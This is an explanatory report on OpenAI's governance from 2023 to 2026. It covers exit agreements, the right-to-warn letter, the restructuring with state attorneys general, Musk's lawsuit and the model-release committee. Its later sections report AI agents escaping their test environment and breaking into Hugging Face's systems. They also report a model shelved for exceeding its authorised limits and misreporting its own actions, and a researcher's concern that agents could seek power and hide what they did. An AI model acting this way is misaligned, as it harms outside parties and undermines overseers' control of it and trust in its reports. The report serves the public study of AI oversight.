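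Taking concerns to the board could also lead to punishment, if Leopold Aschenbrenner's account is right. He worked on the same team until OpenAI fired him that spring, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises his side of the story, as told to an interviewer. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was vulnerable to espionage. After a major security incident, he sent it to the directors, the only people who could dismiss the chief executive, and the human-resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information, and told him that without the memo he would only have got a warning.

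### Sixty days to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that vested, or was earned, over four years. Employees generally expect to keep whatever has vested. But under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for the company that held the units, people who left lost all their units, including the vested ones, unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far.

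The contract required only a release of legal claims, but it let OpenAI decide on acceptable wording. The release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff went much further:

- A non-disparagement clause forbade "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party that were calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It had no end date.
- A secrecy clause forbade signers to reveal the terms to anyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
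- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Disputes went to private arbitration.

Companies that want promises like these usually offer extra severance pay, but OpenAI offered people only the units they had already earned. The release allowed them to give information to government agencies, though there was little government oversight of AI at the time.

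Even those who signed could not be sure their equity would pay out. OpenAI could at any time buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value". Former staff told CNBC that they had filed tax documents valuing their grants at $0, and asked whether a forced sale could leave them with nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. The company also decided who could take part in tender offers, which were almost the only way to turn units into cash.

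Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. The paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days if he did not sign the exit agreement. TIME valued the equity at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, although he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

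Kokotajlo still had to protect confidential information under an agreement he had signed when he joined, but he could say that he had refused to sign the release. Anyone who had signed it risked losing their equity if they mentioned its terms. OpenAI had tied equity to exit agreements since about 2019, and a policy like this can stay hidden for years if every departing employee chooses to keep the money.

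It is less clear how much criticism the clause prevented. Beth Barnes signed it and went on to run METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She said fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and lawyers later told her the agreement was probably unenforceable. She thought other pressures did more to keep researchers quiet, including ordinary confidentiality agreements, a wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the developers' informal power to stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for critics' friends. If she is right, removing the clause would let people give their opinions but not publish most of the evidence for them.

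### Six days in May

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported on the agreements on Friday 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, which did not address the complaint that it had threatened to. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that OpenAI had been fixing the paperwork for "the past month or so", which would mean it started at about the time Kokotajlo refused to sign.

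Vox published more documents the following Wednesday. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them as a sign that Altman did know. Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, had signed an exit letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the equity contract in April 2023 as chief executive of the entity that managed the units.

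Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, which is on page 51, and chief executives sign many contracts that lawyers have drafted. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in a court filing that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was working for Anthropic by then. The documents show that Altman was responsible for the policy and could easily have known about it, but they do not show that he knew.

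Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday 23 May, six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

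Piper said that the exception for mutual clauses applied to Sutskever and probably to Anthropic's leaders, so Sutskever's silence in 2024 is poor evidence that he had no complaints. Some former staff were also unsure what the release meant. OpenAI had told them by email only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and Barnes pointed out that the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left before OpenAI granted equity, asked for permission even to say that he had been under such an agreement. Piper was nonetheless confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone not covered by the exception.

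The rules on selling shares took another month to change. In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity and current employees $10 million. In June OpenAI agreed to treat both groups equally and to stop enforcing its right to force a sale, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2024). The new rules applied even to people who had joined competitors, and Fortune (2024) noted that the Amodeis might therefore be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still held.

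### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo. The four who were still employed there signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

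The signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could make AI companies accountable. Staff knew about risks that the public did not, but whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

1. Make no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not use vested equity to punish critics.
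2. Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the fourth demand. He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, and that product teams would then keep safety staff out of sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Mowshowitz supported the first three demands but thought the fourth would do more harm than good.

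Achiam overstated what the signatories wanted, since they accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed. But until a company created one, its employees would have been free to go public on their own judgement, so his worry was reasonable for that period. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, said they wanted this fallback because an employee who discovered that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments could complain only to OpenAI.

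OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and did not adopt the four demands. Its own staff put little pressure on it to do so. Only four current employees had signed the demands, compared with more than 750 who signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most employees seemed content and that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after.

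### Who was left

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term AGI safety at OpenAI had left by August 2024. He thought they had given up one by one, without coordinating. That made their departures easy for management to withstand. None of them could offer to stay in return for a change of policy, as the staff had done in November 2023, and each departure left fewer people to object to the next decision.

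On 25 September Murati resigned as chief technology officer. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, announced their departures the same day. Altman's position did not visibly weaken. That month there was talk of giving him 7% of OpenAI, a stake that Fortune (2024) valued at $10.5 billion. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo was still at OpenAI.

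The exit contract was much easier to change than the leadership. Vox had the documents, so executives could not dispute their contents. OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping the clause, and every employee stood to benefit, since all would eventually leave. Leike's complaint was harder to prove, and confidentiality agreements kept former staff from publishing much of the evidence. Acting on the complaint would also have meant giving his researchers computing power that other teams wanted.

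The departures may have influenced how OpenAI made safety decisions. On 28 May, eleven days after Leike's posts, the company announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors. VentureBeat described this as an attempt to address safety concerns on the company's own terms. The timing suggests that the resignations played a part, but OpenAI announced the committee when it said it had begun training its next frontier model, so it may have been planning the committee anyway.

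## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: attorneys general, the courts and a new legal structure

By October 2024 OpenAI was planning to remove its business from the control of the nonprofit whose board had dismissed Altman the year before. Shareholders would then have elected the directors who supervise him. The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted, and in May 2025 OpenAI gave up that part of the plan. OpenAI restructured that October, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to choose the commercial company's directors.

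### The plan of December 2024

Since 2019 the nonprofit had managed the business directly, and a cap had limited investors' profits. OpenAI argued that it now needed so much capital that it had to offer investors ordinary shares. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest $40 billion, with half conditional on a restructuring that lifted the cap.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. It would have had only a minority shareholder's powers over the company, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The nonprofit would also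 have lost its right to all profits above the cap.

This plan would have ended the nonprofit's power over the chief executive, so nobody with a duty to put the mission first could have dismissed Altman.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of the plan came out. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, published an open letter against the plan. That month a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, the company still accused the petitioners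 of "serious misconceptions".

The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This is credible because they could have sued to block the conversion, and a long court fight would have put $20 billion of SoftBank's money at risk. The campaigners had no such power, though they probably made it easier for the attorneys general to take a firm position.

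### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" on similar terms the next day. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the new structure.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, can remove them and can halt a model's release |
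| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Covered the whole business through the nonprofit | Almost none | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | 9% to 19% | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

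The Foundation's right to choose directors comes from special shares called Class N, not from the size of its 26% stake. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the "sole power" to appoint the commercial company's directors as long as it holds those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares.

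The Foundation can also remove any director, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

On safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the commercial company but can attend its board meetings and see its directors' papers. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, and anyone who sits on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each organization.

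California also obtained several ways to monitor OpenAI. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives every quarter. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

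### How an attorney general could enforce the terms

If OpenAI broke one of these terms, California's attorney general could sue it in the San Francisco Superior Court, which both sides agreed would hear disputes. The attorney general also keeps the power to supervise charities, and could sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duties. Not For Private Gain suggests this might apply if they kept on directors of the commercial company who were undermining the mission, or allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

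These powers have limits. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and the right to 21 days' notice does not include a veto. An attorney general who opposed a proposed change of control would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a judge to intervene. The notice rule does not cover dismissing a chief executive or releasing a model. The attorneys general would also depend on OpenAI for most of their information. However, Bonta agreed not to object only on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he could reopen the matter if the company had misled him.

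Critics quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought the deal had many gaps. A bigger problem may be that the attorneys general have already used their best leverage. In 2025 OpenAI needed them not to object, and delay hurt the company. Now they have to win in court to force the company to act against its wishes, and delay would usually help OpenAI.

### Dismissing the chief executive under the new rules

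If OpenAI's directors lost confidence in Altman again, the commercial company's board could ordinarily dismiss him as chief executive by majority vote. Unlike the nonprofit's directors in 2023, the commercial company's directors cannot remove one another, so Altman would remain a director unless the Foundation's board also voted him off.

The Foundation has no direct vote on who is chief executive, but it could also reverse the dismissal by replacing the directors who voted for it with others who would rehire him. It could force a dismissal on a reluctant board in the same way. Most of the same people sit on both boards, so a reversal by the Foundation would probably mean that some directors had changed their minds, as Sutskever did in 2023.

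Shareholders would find a reversal much harder. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, the other shareholders have 74% of the votes between them. To reach two-thirds without the Foundation, they would need

0.667 / 0.74 ≈ 90%

of the remaining votes. Microsoft's stake is about as large as the Foundation's, so the rest could not remove anyone if both were opposed. Even with the votes, they could take out only a third of the directors in the first year, and the Foundation would fill the empty seats. Investors had no vote at all in November 2023, so this is a new power, but it is far slower than Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff, which took a weekend.

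The directors' duties have changed too. In a dispute about safety or security, directors of the commercial company could still argue, as Sutskever said Toner did, that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. They would also have to weigh the shareholders' losses if the dispute was about candour or bad management. WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not caused the 2023 dismissal, so directors in the same position today would have a weaker legal argument for standing by their decision. A court would probably still defer to them under the business judgment rule.

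OpenAI would now have to give California 21 days' notice before a merger like the one the old board discussed with Anthropic, about five times as long as the whole crisis lasted. But no such rule applies to employees who leave for a competitor or investors who suspend a share sale, and pressure from these two groups did the most to bring Altman back.

The board might also struggle to find a successor. Parekh writes in *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, that Brockman took over most of OpenAI's day-to-day operations after several executives left in 2026, and that he answers only to Altman. Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. To avoid repeating their predecessors' mistake with Murati, directors would need the support of Brockman, or of someone else the staff would follow, before dismissing Altman.

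### The same people on both boards

When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board, so the Foundation's directors were supposed to supervise themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that if the directors were loyal mainly to the commercial company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors would be "effectively meaningless".

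The campaigners added that, in that case, the power would mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. They cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. So a power that the attorneys general presented as a safeguard for the mission may also have suited OpenAI's management.

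Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals. But she doubts that directors who sit on both boards can keep their roles separate. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). She also pointed out that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to disclose so little.

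The Foundation has its own financial reasons to favour growth. It will receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which put the whole company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would take it to around $5 trillion even if the company issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of additional shares could bias release decisions towards speed. A director with no personal stake might still want the money for the Foundation's charitable work.

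OpenAI has responded by appointing directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined Kolter in that role in September 2026, about a month before the deadline for a second such director. He attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors stay off the commercial board. California's memorandum specifies "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. Read literally, this would require someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 to leave the commercial board, but Christiano was new to the Foundation's board.

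Observer rights should help with a problem that the 2023 board had, since Kolter and Christiano can learn what the commercial directors learn without relying on Altman to tell them. But the two cannot outvote the Foundation directors who sit on both boards. The commercial board also decides which of its own members count as independent. Separating the boards completely would have drawbacks too, because a Foundation board with no role in the business might know less about it and find it harder to win the staff's trust. A better compromise would probably be for the boards to share a few members while most Foundation directors sit only on the Foundation board, though neither state asked for this.

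### Musk v. OpenAI

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk was trying to enforce OpenAI's mission in court. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. He sued in 2024, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and Altman's removal from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. If he had won, a judge could have removed Altman from the board without a vote by directors or shareholders.

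OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to reject four of Musk's claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, fraud and unjust enrichment. The jury eventually considered two of them: that OpenAI and its leaders had broken a charitable trust (a duty to use donated money for its charitable purpose) and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

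Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a liability phase and a possible remedies phase, and limited the jury to advising her (Daily Journal, *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. She accepted their finding at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026).

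Musk had three years to sue, but he and OpenAI disagreed about when that period began. OpenAI argued that he could not claim for any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. His direct donations had stopped in 2017, and OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. According to the Daily Journal, the judge had twice refused to dismiss the case on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts, so she left the question to the jury.

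The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, The Decoder (2026) reported. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury also did not decide on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult because the verdict rested on a finding of fact, which appeals courts seldom overturn. In July she issued an order that could allow Musk's separate antitrust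 claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to be heard, but she was sceptical of them, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026).

The case shows how hard it is for a donor, even the world's richest person, to enforce a nonprofit's mission. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, creating a for-profit arm in 2019, taking larger investments later and adopting ordinary shares in 2025. A donor who objected to the first step would have had to sue by about 2022, when it would have been difficult to prove much harm because investors' profits were still capped and the nonprofit was still in charge. By waiting for clearer evidence, the donor risked losing, as Musk did.

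The attorneys general were in a much better position than Musk. They represent the public, so they could act without having donated, and they intervened before the restructuring took effect. They got binding terms without a trial. The verdict does not stop them from suing OpenAI, since they were not parties to Musk's case and Bonta reserved all his rights in the memorandum.

Musk's lawsuit did what they had not and put people involved in the 2023 dismissal under oath. He has an interest in damaging a competitor, so his lawyers' version of events calls for caution, but disinterested people rarely have the money or legal standing to bring a case like this.

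### What a share listing could change

The verdict removed an obstacle to a stock market listing for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). On 8 June 2026 the company announced that it had confidentially filed an S-1, the registration statement US regulators require before a listing. It disclosed the filing because it expected the news to leak, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported.

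OpenAI's listing date has since moved back. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, which he called an "ill-advised moment", and said the company had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that market conditions were not the cause. Altman may well mean what he said about safety, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Dina noted that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening.

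The Foundation would keep its Class N shares after a listing, so other shareholders still could not choose the directors, but the listing would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake. If OpenAI issued 10% more shares, that stake would fall from 26% to 23.6%, and the other shareholders would need about 87% of their votes to remove a director instead of 90%. Several large share issues would make removal even easier, though the yearly limit on removals would still apply.

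If OpenAI went public, it would probably count as a controlled company, since the Foundation appoints all the directors, and could opt out of some stock-exchange rules on board independence. Its agreement with California would still require a majority of independent directors, and audit, pay and nominating committees made up only of independent directors, as stock-exchange rules do for most listed companies.

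Investors and the public would also learn more. A listed company has to publish regular accounts and disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. This would partly address Aprill's complaint about secrecy. It would also give directors information about the business that the chief executive could not easily withhold.

However, the share price could make a dismissal harder. In November 2023 employees had to guess how Altman's removal would affect the value of their shares, and the clearest sign they got was Thrive's decision to suspend the tender offer. In a listed company, employees and outside shareholders such as pension funds would see the loss within minutes. Directors with a good case against a chief executive would have very little time to explain it before investors and staff began demanding a reversal.

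Investors might also press the Foundation to give up its control over the board, before or after the listing. The Foundation's board could agree, but it would have to notify California 21 days before consenting to a charter amendment that removed its right to appoint directors. If OpenAI needed that change to complete a share sale, the attorney general could again threaten a costly delay.

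## OpenAI, 2026: who can stop the release of a model

OpenAI's directors can stop the company from releasing a particular model, which is a less drastic step than dismissing the chief executive. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to launch, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can overrule that decision. The committee has had some version of this power since September 2024, and there is no public sign that it has ever used it.

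### From test results to a launch

The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development of any "Critical" model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

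Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a new frontier model. The decision goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests to estimate whether the model has reached a threshold, and put the results in a report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts.
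3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the risk that remains. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited launch.
4. Altman or his delegate makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk is left.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

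The advisory group has limited power. Altman or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Either can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so Altman also has the final say on the rules unless the board intervenes. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades developers on safety, recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group.

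The framework doesn't require Altman to wait for the committee's approval before releasing a model. If the committee does nothing, the model is released, so the directors have to notice a problem and act, preferably before the launch. They have more to go on than what Altman tells them, because OpenAI has to document the reports the advisory group receives and the reasons for its decisions. Employees can also ask for a summary. Records like these might have settled Murati's allegation about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review.

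### Kolter's committee

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and the group could only make recommendations. He left that September, and OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay launches until its safety concerns were dealt with, as Fortune (2024) reported. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI named three other members: D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

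Since October 2025 the committee's power has also rested on OpenAI's agreement with California. Stokel-Walker notes that the committee can now halt a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. This matters because OpenAI's management sets those thresholds. The committee also considers a wider range of concerns than the framework covers. Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that its work was "not just talking about existential concerns", and it could, for example, object to a chatbot that harmed people's mental health.

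Of these four, only Kolter did not sit on the commercial company's board, so the other three people who could halt a launch were also responsible for the business that would lose revenue if they did.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

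Christiano (2026) gives his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He thinks AI may soon be able to do AI research without people, and that within six months of that point, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in nearly a decade. He also fears that because developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, the agents could seek power and hide what they have done.

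Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he includes slowing development among the steps a developer can take alone. The committee therefore has a member who can assess technical evidence himself and has said publicly that slowing down may be necessary. He also wants people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can hardly judge the committee that way while OpenAI discloses so little about how its boards work.

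### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. No person directed the individual steps. The incident is a good case for judging OpenAI's oversight because its staff had two warnings beforehand.

The first warning sign came in late May, when an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet from an environment that should have been closed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The second came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The on-call staff traced it to the agents and decided they did not need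 to stop the evaluation (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to Tom's Hardware, but did not yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI took several days to realise this, and the two companies did not discuss it until about 20 July, CTech reported. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its team first saw models reaching the internet.

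Altman and other senior executives presumably knew by 21 July, but no date has emerged for when they or the directors first heard. The date matters because directors who heard in June and left the evaluation running would have misjudged the risk, whereas if they first heard in late July, the fault was that nobody had told them earlier. The later date seems more likely, since the engineers had not recognised how serious the May traffic was and the on-call staff had judged that the June alert did not justify a halt.

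The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would have been little use here anyway, because these agents did their damage during internal testing, before any release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, outlines what should happen after a possible safety incident. Staff determine how severe it is and notify "appropriate internal teams". The outline does not require them to tell the directors.

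OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. Their 91-page report therefore did not cover the May and June decisions, when staff had the best chance of preventing the break-in. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed both warnings itself in a 37-page technical report on the same day, 26 August. (It later dismissed safety researchers who had worked on the investigation, a decision that Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, covers.)

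Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The pause is probably the best evidence that the framework influences OpenAI's decisions, since the company had promised in writing to halt development at that threshold. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the framework gives Altman or his delegate the final say on whether new safeguards are good enough.

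OpenAI has not said who decided to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The company had broken up the team in July and given its work to senior staff in other teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost their job. However, the advisory group and the committee may now have to put together the overall view of a model's dangers that one team used to give them.

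OpenAI has since extended its safety checks to training. On 28 September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing a major training run that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In November it said that it could stop a research job within 35 seconds of being told to, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. This shortens the delay only after somebody decides to stop a job, and in June the on-call staff, who could apparently have stopped the evaluation, saw no need to. OpenAI also said it would stop jobs automatically if monitoring detected a model reaching the internet. That would do more to prevent a repeat, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger.

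### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says people had expected a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help.

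Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company did not release the model because it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised limits and one of whether it reported its own actions properly (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). These are sensible reasons not to release a model meant to work unsupervised, particularly so soon after the Hugging Face incident. But outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. The framework calls for "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception and similar behaviour, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

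Jain explained the decision but may not have made it, since the framework assigned it to Altman or his delegate. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part. No public report credits the committee with halting the model, though its members may have argued against the launch in private. If management withdrew the model first, the committee would not have needed to halt it.

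The episode is evidence that OpenAI's management will give up an important launch for safety reasons. OpenAI probably gave up less than it appears, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so customers already had something new. The episode is also weak evidence of what would happen if Altman wanted to release a model and the committee did not.

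Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves a fair amount of credit, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies to the committee as well as to Altman, because the committee is part of the organisation that built the model. The committee is more independent than Altman, but it cannot stop a competitor from releasing a model, and a competitor with a worse model may have no such committee.

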